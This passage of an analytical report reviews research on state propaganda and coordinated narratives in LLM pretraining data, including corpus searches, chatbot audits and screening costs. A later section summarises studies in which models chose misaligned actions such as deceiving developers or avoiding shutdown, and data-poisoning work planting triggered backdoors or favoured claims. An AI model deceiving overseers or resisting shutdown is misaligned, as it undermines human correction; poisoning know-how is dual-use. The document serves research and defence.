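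A model's answer may not be independent evidence for attribution. If the model's training data included news coverage of the Pravda network, it might name TigerWeb only because that coverage did. An analyst who counted the answer as confirmation would be counting VIGINUM's finding twice.

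## What searches of pretraining data for state narratives have found

Common Crawl holds pages from the Pravda network, but it takes separate evidence to show that a model trained on them, and more to show that they changed its answers. For a model to train on a page, its developer has to use the archive that contains the page, and the page has to get through the developer's filters and deduplication. Even then, the page is one of billions the model trains on. It may have no visible effect, because other pages may contradict it and later training teaches the model how to answer questions.

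Four studies from 2026 searched for state media in pretraining data, each from a different starting point. Waight and colleagues started from the texts themselves, including the Chinese newspaper scripts described earlier. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* started from the web addresses of known influence operations. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues) used a worldwide list of state media outlets. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues were building a language model and wanted to keep Russian propaganda out of its training data.

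| Study | Starting point | Method | Main result | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | About 620,000 Chinese articles that the state wrote or selected | Five-word overlap | 3.1 million matching pages in CulturaX | Rewordings, translations, state texts outside the collection |
| DFRLab | Domains of known operations | Address search, then prompts to one model | About 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl | Copies on other sites |
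| Li and colleagues | 1,183 outlet addresses | Address search | 118 million pages in the FineWeb corpora | Copies on other sites |
| Bergmanis and colleagues | Blacklisted domains and unwanted topics | Address search, then topic clusters | About 5% of Russian documents removed | Propaganda on other topics |

### State wording in Chinese web pages

Waight and colleagues combined the newspaper scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and shows its users approved news. Removing duplicates left about 620,000 texts. The researchers compared these with the 189 million pages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl.

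A page counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state text. If the page and the state text each have 500 distinct sequences, they must share at least 100. If the page has 2,000 and the state text has 500, they must share at least 200, or 40% of the state text's sequences, so a brief quotation on a long page would not count.

The researchers chose this cut-off after two assistants read pairs of newspaper scripts and web pages at several levels of similarity and judged whether one text had copied the other or both had copied a third. For pairs just above the cut-off, with a similarity of 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, so precision for copying is high. The assistants agreed on 88.2% of all sampled pairs (kappa 0.66). In this check, the researchers didn't measure recall or include articles from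 the app.

By this measure Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was between 3.28% and 23.98% for pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, while pages about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Part of that difference arises because pages that mention political subjects, such as a Party congress, are often official documents.

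Most of the matches are not reprints. When the assistants also judged whether the two texts in each pair had the same main subject, their most common answer was that at least one text had no central focus. Many web pages combine several items, only one of which overlaps with a state text. In other cases, the shared words are standard official phrasing, which can appear in documents about different events. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this phrasing probably explains more of the matches than the crawling of newspapers that had to print scripts. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, not how many articles were planted, and it could include a town council notice that repeats a Party phrase.

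Only 12% of the matching pages were on a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still have kept nearly nine in ten of the matching pages. The researchers searched for government addresses and 3,383 Chinese news sites, and they probably missed some, so the true share may be higher. But the matches were spread very widely. The ten domains with the most matches had about 21,000 between them, less than 1% of the total, and included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

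The study's best-known comparison is that state-coordinated documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That ratio counts state-coordinated text wherever it appears, but counts only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own domain. When the researchers matched the text of Wikipedia articles in the same way, they found copies in 0.13% of the corpus. This lowers the ratio to about 12 to one, which is a fairer figure and still a large gap.

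### Completing state phrases

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from the state texts. They used lasso regression, a statistical method, to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished the state texts from other Chinese web pages, and another 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the normalised edit distance between the model's continuation and the real ending was below 0.4.

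Five versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 each completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary web phrases, many of which seem to be website disclaimers.

These percentages don't estimate how much of the training data is state text. A model can repeat only a small part of what it trained on (about 1%, by one estimate for the older model GPT-J), and the researchers picked phrases that occur often, which models are more likely to memorise. Some are strings of slogans, such as the "Four Confidences", which a model could learn from any page that quotes the Party.

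A second test used longer passages to look for whole articles. The researchers took three sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus alone completed 26. Some of these were easy to complete. One is a photo caption about a rocket launch followed by a report that opens with the same sentence, so a model could complete it by copying the prompt. Others are condolence messages from Xi Jinping, which follow a fixed form.

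The passage about a 2015 Chinese interest-rate cut is better evidence. Three models continued it in nearly the original words and gave both new rates correctly, though neither rate was in the prompt. The models had very likely trained on a copy of the report, but their completions don't show whether that copy came from a Party newspaper, a bank's website or a foreign news service.

### Training a model on the scripts

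Having seen a text doesn't mean that a model answers differently because of it. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues continued the training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They ran the experiment three times with different Chinese documents, up to 64,000 in each run:

- scripted newspaper articles
- newspaper articles that were not scripted but had similar topics, dates and lengths
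- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, with state-coordinated text excluded

Each version then received the same training in following English instructions. For 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o judged whether that version's answers or the original model's were more favourable to the Chinese government. The original model had received only the instruction training.

The second and third runs are controls, because training on any Chinese text might make a model friendlier towards the Chinese government. All three runs had that effect, but it was largest with the scripted articles. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it was. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it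 was not and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful result because both sets came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics. It suggests that the scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

However, the exposure was far heavier than in ordinary pretraining. Every document in the first run was a script, whereas about one in 60 Chinese pages in CulturaX matched a state text. The scripts also came late in training, and later documents tend to have more influence than earlier ones. The researchers say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but they don't know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models.

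The study's evidence on commercial models is indirect. Researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could not tell which language each had come from. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. State media in the training data could explain this difference, but so could other Chinese writing, particularly if censors had removed criticism from it.

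A wider comparison covered 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is consistent with state media shaping the training data, but countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains all their results. The Llama experiment and the corpus search support that argument better than the language comparisons do.

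### Russian and Chinese operations in Common Crawl

Searching by web address takes much less work than comparing texts, because Common Crawl lets anyone query its list of archived pages. DFRLab searched that list for the Pravda network's English-language site and found that the number of archived articles rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages so that crawlers can find them. Search engines also use sitemaps, so the file isn't evidence that the operators were thinking of AI. 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion pages. DFRLab nonetheless says this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of Russian foreign policy. That could happen on a narrow subject that few other sites cover, but the study didn't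 test it. Its test model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data ending in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

DFRLab could still use that model to test whether it would reproduce older propaganda. A base model has not been trained as a chatbot and continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest.

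One of the articles, published by RT in January 2023, repeated the false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The researchers then tested text from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to the Doppelgänger operation. The model reproduced none of it, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023.

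DFRLab correctly concludes that being archived does not guarantee that a page was used for training, and Meta does filter and deduplicate its data first. But the failed test doesn't show that Meta's filters removed the Doppelgänger pages. A successful completion is good evidence that a model trained on a text, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because models can repeat so little of their training text. Llama could have trained on all 10,000 pages and still failed. Repetition may explain just as well as filtering why Llama completed the RT article but not the Doppelgänger pages. The RT article was in the archive at least 17 times, and other sites may have copied it, while many of the Doppelgänger pages may have been there only once. DFRLab also doesn't say how many articles it tried from each source, so a success rate can't be calculated.

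DFRLab's heading that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs" is also stronger than the test supports, because a model can learn a claim from many differently worded pages without being able to reproduce any of them word for word.

The search also found pages with no article text on websites run by Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose sites carry Chinese state media under other names. Many of these pages load their text with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without their text. The researchers opened several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them. Someone who counted only web addresses would have reported a large Chinese presence in the archive.

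Paid press releases on the same sites don't depend on JavaScript, and Common Crawl saved them in full. Llama reproduced almost word for word a press release about an Iraq War documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But companies pay for press releases to appear on many sites at once, so the model may have learned this one from another site. DFRLab would have needed to search the archive for the text as well as the web address to find out.

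### Why the controlled share rose from 39% to 93%

Li and colleagues also searched by web address, but for ordinary state media rather than covert operations. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over the media they own or fund. A language model suggested a web address for each outlet, and the researchers checked the addresses by hand. They extracted every page on those domains from FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages). Their dataset, *WorldStateMedia*, has 118 million pages from 136 countries.

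The researchers divided the outlets into "controlled" ones, such as RT and Xinhua, and "independent" ones, such as the BBC. In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but the percentage is a share of state media pages and not of the whole corpus. Multiplying it by state media's share of all pages gives a different picture:

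| Share of English FineWeb pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the corpus was only slightly higher in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half what it was in early 2017. The share from independent outlets fell by about 95% between 2013 and 2025. The disappearance of outlets like the BBC accounted for most of the rise to 93%.

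The change came in two steps. In autumn 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady, raising the controlled share from 36% to 60%. Li and colleagues attribute this to more controlled content. But the two crawls were only about a month apart, so a change in which pages Common Crawl collected seems more likely than a sudden burst of publishing. The second step came in 2024 and 2025, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The researchers attribute this to independent publishers starting to block crawlers.

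The results also depend on how the database labels outlets. The researchers applied its 2025 ratings to every year, even for outlets whose status had changed. In 2025, the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This change makes the United States the largest source of controlled English pages, with about 9.2 million to Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, in this case from 33% to 82%. The trend is therefore real, but a "controlled" outlet isn't necessarily foreign or hostile.

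State media make up a much larger share of the data in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, and most of those pages come from state-controlled outlets. They also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of those come from independent broadcasters. A model trained on this corpus will learn a good deal of its Uyghur from state media, whether or not any government intended that.

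For Chinese, the state media share is only 0.2%, about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two studies used different corpora and counted different things. An address search includes a state newspaper's football reports, while a text search can match pages that don't belong to a news outlet. Even so, we would expect a large gap if most copies of state text are on other people's websites. An address search reliably finds what an outlet published under its own name but is nearly useless for finding copies on other sites.

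### Removing Russian documents from TildeOpen

Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde, a Latvian company, used this kind of search to filter the data on which they trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, including Russian. They did so because Russian state-controlled media spread falsehoods across the web, which then reach AI systems trained on it. They first removed blacklisted sites, drawing on bans within the European Union such as those of Latvia's media regulator.

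The remaining data still contained Russian text with strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian messages, which fits the finding that most copies of Chinese state text were outside the obvious domains. The researchers then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, an older method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. Altogether, the filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

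Like the story clusters described earlier, topic clusters group propaganda with other writing on the same subject, so the filter could also have deleted history essays, gay Russians' accounts of their lives and exiled Russian journalists' reports on the war.

The filtering is also likely to miss some propaganda, because the clustering applied only to Russian documents. A German or Polish translation of the same propaganda would stay in the data unless its domain was on a blacklist. The Pravda network publishes in both languages.

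The paper by Bergmanis and colleagues is evidence that a developer can filter this way, but it doesn't establish that the filter works. They don't estimate how much legitimate text they lost, and they don't compare the model with one trained on the unfiltered data, which would show whether the filter changed its answers about Russia or Ukraine. Their benchmarks measure grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge. Their decision to filter this way may still have been sensible, since 5% is a modest loss and a small company can't read millions of documents.

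### The dispute over chatbot answers

Most of the public argument about Russian propaganda in AI has been about what chatbots say. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on a test of ten leading chatbots using false claims from the Pravda network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated a claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the chatbots tested, which included ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

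Seven months later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure from another audit. They put 13 questions to each of four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2) four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues took only five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. Three more concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The last five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. For every question, the researchers asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.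 They say that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and that it did not publish the full set or its rules for scoring answers.

The choice of claims can't explain the whole gap. The five NewsGuard questions produced 160 of the 416 answers, so even if all 21 failures had come from those questions, their failure rate would be 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33.5%. The rest of the gap may come from how NewsGuard worded its questions, which other claims and chatbots it included, or how it scored the answers. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, about six weeks after NewsGuard publicised the errors, so developers may also have fixed some of them by then.

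They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The published breakdown has a separate category for debunking, so this criticism holds only if NewsGuard miscategorized answers, which outsiders can't check without seeing them.

Neither audit measured what was in the training data. The chatbots in the second audit could search the web while answering, so a false claim in an answer may have come from a page found in that search. The links in the answers suggest that this happened. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 28 came from Copilot, 6 from Grok-2 and none from ChatGPT-4o or Gemini. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the difference between Copilot and ChatGPT probably comes more from their search systems than from their training data.

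Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations came in answers to the NewsGuard questions or the obscure ones, and none in answers to the three well-known claims. This supports their explanation, but they wrote the obscure questions to match Pravda stories, so a search engine was bound to find those stories relevant. A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting any of them.

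Some news coverage treated NewsGuard's result as proof that chatbots had been trained on the network's articles. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". DFRLab's count makes it doubtful that this explains the chatbots' answers, at least for English pages collected by Common Crawl. The archive held only 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published its audit. But developers also run their own crawlers, and the network mostly copies stories that RT and others have already published, so the models may have learned some of the same claims elsewhere.

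The 5% figure also doesn't show that the training data were clean. A model can be trained on a false claim and still reject it, because the data also included rebuttals or because later training made it more cautious on such questions. To separate these possibilities, an auditor would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the Pravda pages. Only a developer, or a researcher with a fully open model and enough computing power, could make that comparison.

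## Which methods work for coordinated narratives about AI

A developer has two reasons to look for coordinated narratives about AI in its training data. Text about data centres, chip exports or regulation may change a model's answers about those subjects. Text about how AI systems behave may also change how the model behaves, because developers train a chatbot to answer as an AI system.

### How text about AI affects a model

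Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model adopts the AI behaviour described in its training data. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, and changed only the text about AI. One version trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most documents about AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other.

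Each model then answered questions that offered an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions. They held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect extended beyond the matched questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
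|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra negative documents had a small effect, and only on the matched questions, even though they amounted to about 5 billion tokens. A campaign of 10,000 pages with 1,000 tokens each would supply 10 million tokens, 500 times fewer. Removing AI text had a larger effect, but the blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the change can't be attributed to negative narratives alone.

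Some of the differences lasted through post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra negative documents also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers did find lasting harm when they added negative documents only near the end of pretraining. They trained each version once, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps.

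Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that later training can easily override such effects. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that assign ships to trade routes according to a fictional charter. They then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

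In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change. The researchers planted an artificial charter, so the result may not carry over to ordinary web text. But it suggests that a narrative from pretraining matters most where later training gives the model no contrary examples.

### Why 250 documents is not a threshold

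People who warn about propaganda in training data often cite a finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) that 250 documents are enough to compromise a model. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they mixed malicious documents into the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

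Souly and colleagues' attack made a model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, so DFRLab stretches the finding when it says that 250 documents can compromise a model's "answers". An attacker can choose a trigger that rarely appears elsewhere, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other text. But a model trained on the claim that data centres raise electricity bills also learns from other pages on the subject, and the claim matters only if it changes the model's answers to ordinary questions. Souly and colleagues leave open how much text other behaviours would need and whether the effect would survive realistic post-training.

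Experiments with false facts suggest that no single share of false text is enough to change a model's answers in every case. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), more answers became false as the share of false text rose, and some facts were easier to change than others under the same training schedule.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a narrative by planting short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of small models. The planted text made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens and raised the rate at which the models preferred the favoured company by 3 to 21 percentage points.

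Based on their figures, the absolute amount of text may matter for claims too. A model with 65 million parameters shifted by 9.5 points after training on about 260,000 planted tokens. One with 709 million parameters shifted by 11.1 points after about 284,000, although it had trained on 11 times as much other text. This isn't a clean comparison, because the models also differed in size. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction training, especially in the larger models. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, a shift of only about 3 points remained. Current commercial models are far larger, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for a political narrative in one of them.

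### Who has coordinated messages about AI

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group generated comments and images claiming that new AI data centres were raising electricity prices for ordinary families. OpenAI called this operation "Data Center Bandwagon" and acknowledged that the debate the campaign tried to manipulate was legitimate. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), the campaign used true information.

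Supporters of the AI industry have run hidden campaigns too. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), someone has probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that largely favour the industry. The articles included defences of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers". Most posts did not mention payment. One was labelled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, an advocacy group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

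Much larger sums go into election campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 US midterms. Some of this spending produces text that no narrative search would connect. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, covers more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Both ads served the same industry's interests, but they made opposite appeals and their slogans had nothing to do with AI.

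Groups that worry about AI also coordinate, often openly, through petitions, open letters and suggested messages to legislators. Which covert cases have been documented may depend as much on who investigated as on who runs campaigns. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres and investigates misuse of its own products. Model Republic has links to The Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies.

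These cases also mostly involve social media posts and videos, which may never reach a training corpus. The articles that the influencers promoted are more likely to be included. None of the corpus searches in the previous section looked for campaigns about AI. Tice and colleagues searched their data for text about AI, but they didn't try to separate coordinated text from independent writing. A company may have searched for such campaigns without publishing the results.

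### What deduplication does to the evidence

A pretraining corpus has no account data, its dates are crawl dates, and deduplication may have removed most copies of a text. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on data deduplicated across all crawls performed worse. The WorldStateMedia collection inherits the remaining duplicates. Li and colleagues count 118 million articles in it, but only 58 million if they keep one version of each web address. Nearly all the difference is in English, where the count falls from 79 million to 21 million.

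Those 60 million extra records come from repeat visits to the same pages, so they are not evidence of copying between sites. In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical, and the rest differed only in details such as headers and page layout.

Counting copies in such a corpus could therefore badly mislead an analyst. Suppose the contractor put the original Veldra text on 40 websites, an unconnected blogger published one post about something else, and a crawler visited every page in three separate crawls.

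| What the analyst counts | Contractor's text | Blogger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the raw archive | 120 | 3 |
| Records after deduplicating within each crawl | 3 | 3 |
| Records after deduplicating across all crawls | 1 | 1 |
| Different websites before deduplication | 40 | 1 |

After either kind of deduplication, the campaign looks exactly like the blog post. Developers should therefore count copies before deduplicating, and count websites rather than records. This need not take much extra work, because deduplication software already finds the groups of matching pages. The developer only has to save each group's size, list of domains and earliest crawl date. The number of records left after deduplication is also worth saving, because it indicates how often the model would train on the text.

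Saving the domains also keeps later searches by web address from missing text. Deduplication software might keep the copy of the Veldra text from a hospital newsletter and delete the copies from the contractor's own sites. A search for the contractor's addresses would then find nothing, even though the text would still be in the corpus.

Repeated crawls of the same page can also help. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing them, treating newly added outside material as higher risk, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. A developer can make these checks only if it has kept the older versions and the page's structure.

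Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of planted claims survived rewriting. Rewriting changes the wording, so copy detection has to run first, but a method that compares claims could still work afterwards.

### How each method handles the six texts

The table applies the methods from earlier sections to the six Veldra texts. The contractor wrote all of them except the rebuttal and the nurse's post.

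| Method | Evidence needed | What survives in a corpus | Likely result and errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy detection | Text and number of copies | Text, but the number only if someone saved it | Finds the light edit, may miss the template variant, misses the paraphrase | Low |
| Template recovery | Several versions of one text | Versions different enough to escape deduplication | Finds the light edit and template variant, misses the paraphrase | Low once the versions are grouped |
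| Clustering by meaning | Text | Most of it | Probably groups all six, including the rebuttal | High for a whole corpus |
| Stance detection | Text and a named target | Most of it | Can remove the rebuttal but keeps the nurse's post | Moderate |
| Claim comparison | Text and a written claim | Most of it | Finds the campaign's texts and the nurse's post, may accept the rebuttal | Moderate for a shortlist, prohibitive for all pairs |
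| Domain search | Web addresses and a list of suspect sites | Addresses of the copies that remain | Finds the campaign's texts only if their sites are on the list | Very low |
| Links between sites | Many shared stories and publication dates | Addresses, but few reliable dates | Finds nothing from one story, may link the sites if they share many | Moderate |
| Human investigation | Ownership, payment or account records | Almost nothing, so analysts must look elsewhere | Can separate the nurse from the campaign if records exist | High |

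Claim comparison is the best of these methods for finding a known narrative, because it can match paraphrases of the narrative without also matching rebuttals. Clustering is worth the effort mainly when nobody knows which narratives to look for. Copy detection is worse at finding reworded text, but the number of websites with matching text is the best evidence of coordination available in a corpus.

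Methods that rely on timing lose the most, and no method that uses only the text can exclude the nurse.

### What clustering a whole corpus would cost

Hanley and colleagues clustered 428 million passages in the equivalent of 12 days on one A100 chip. English FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens, which at 0.75 words per token is about 11 trillion words, or roughly 110 billion passages of 100 words. That is about 257 times as many, so if computing time rose in proportion, clustering them would take about 3,100 chip-days. A company with 1,000 A100s could finish in just over three days.

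That estimate is probably too low, because the system treats 100 words as a maximum and many paragraphs are shorter. If the average passage had 50 words, there would be about 225 billion of them. The 12 days also cover only the clustering, and the developer would first have to compute an embedding for every passage. With 768 numbers per embedding and two bytes per number, the embeddings for 110 billion passages would need about 170 terabytes.

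The computation required may also grow faster than the collection. The algorithm compares each passage with the centres of the existing clusters, so the total work depends on the number of passages multiplied by the number of clusters. A larger and more varied collection will have more clusters.

| If the number of clusters | Chip-days for 110 billion passages |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3,100 |
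| Grows with the square root of the number of passages | 49,000 |
| Grows in proportion to the number of passages | 790,000 |

The worst of these cases would take 1,000 chips more than two years. Newer chips are faster, and software can compare each passage with only some of the centres, but it may then miss the best match.

A developer interested only in AI could select the relevant text first. The blocklist used by Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of their data. If the same share of passages were relevant, about 10 billion would remain. Clustering them would take about 290 chip-days, assuming that computing time grows in proportion to the number of passages. But a blocklist would miss a page about "the hospital's new system" that didn't mention AI.

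### A worked example of screening

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents about AI, and 10,000 of them belong to a campaign. Suppose also that a first search finds 90% of the campaign's documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These error rates would be reasonably good for a first search.

If p is the campaign's share of the documents, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

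$$\text{precision}=\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)F}$$

Here p is 0.0001. The search returns 9,000 campaign documents and 499,950 false alarms, so its precision is 9,000/508,950, or about 1.8%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise precision only to 3.5%. To reach 50% precision, the search could wrongly flag no more than one in about 11,000 non-campaign documents.

Later checks have to do most of the work. Suppose that 40,000 of the false alarms make the campaign's claim sincerely and that the rest don't make it at all. The later steps might then perform as follows:

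- A claim check keeps 90% of the documents that make the claim, whoever wrote them, and 2% of the rest.
- Domain evidence keeps 80% of the remaining campaign documents and 2% of the others.
- Human reviewers keep 95% of the remaining campaign documents and 10% of the others.

| After | Campaign documents | Other documents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 9,000 | 499,950 | 1.8% |
| Claim check | 8,100 | 45,199 | 15% |
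| Domain evidence | 6,480 | 904 | 88% |
| Human review | 6,156 | 90 | 99% |

Nearly all the documents on the final list belong to the campaign, but the list misses almost 40% of the campaign's documents. The example also assumes a strict claim check. In the bioweapons study, GPT-4o without fine-tuning accepted about a fifth of the non-matching pairs that reached it. At that rate, precision after the claim check would be 6%. Even a perfect claim check would raise precision to only 18%, because the 40,000 sincere documents also make the claim.

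The result therefore depends heavily on the domain evidence. Investigators can often save work by examining one website and applying the result to all its pages. But only 12% of the web pages that matched Chinese state text were on known government or news domains. If domain evidence kept the same share of this campaign's documents, 972 would remain, along with 904 from outside the campaign, and precision would be about 52%. Domain evidence would help even less with posts on a large platform.

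The computing cost of the claim check is manageable. At the prices Waight and colleagues paid in 2024, listing the claims in all 508,950 flagged documents and comparing each with one written claim would cost about $11,000. Human time is more limited. At two minutes per document, one person would need about six weeks to read the 7,384 documents that remain after the domain check, and more than eight years to read everything from the first search. Two minutes is enough to judge what a page claims, but usually not enough to find out who paid for it.

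The developer also needs to measure these error rates. A random sample of the documents that the screen did not flag would contain hardly any from the campaign, so it would be a poor way to estimate recall. Planting known examples in a test copy of the corpus would help measure recall if the examples resemble real campaign text.

### False alarms particular to AI

Companies announce new models and partnerships in press releases that hundreds of websites may print word for word. These releases would score very high on a count of matching sites. They are coordinated and promote a view of AI, but they usually name the company that issued them. A developer that wants less marketing in its training data could reasonably give them less weight without calling them covert.

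Open letters produce the same pattern because their signatories do coordinate, and they say so publicly. A letter calling for a pause in AI development may appear in full on many sites, and its signatories may repeat its phrases for years. Removing such letters as propaganda would delete part of the record of the debate.

Fiction is harder for software to recognise. A novel in which a machine deceives its makers contains the same claims about AI behaviour as a sincere warning, although its author asserts none of them. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used was designed to catch evil AI characters such as HAL 9000. Fiction can also come from an organised project. A team called Hyperstition curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, and Tice and colleagues used stories from this team in some of their experiments. If such stories appeared on the open web, it would be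 correct to classify them as coordinated, but a developer might want to keep them.

A classifier trained to find hostile narratives about AI could easily flag safety research too. Safety papers and tests describe in detail how an AI system might deceive people, and many of them discuss the same few scenarios, though their purpose is to prevent the behaviour.

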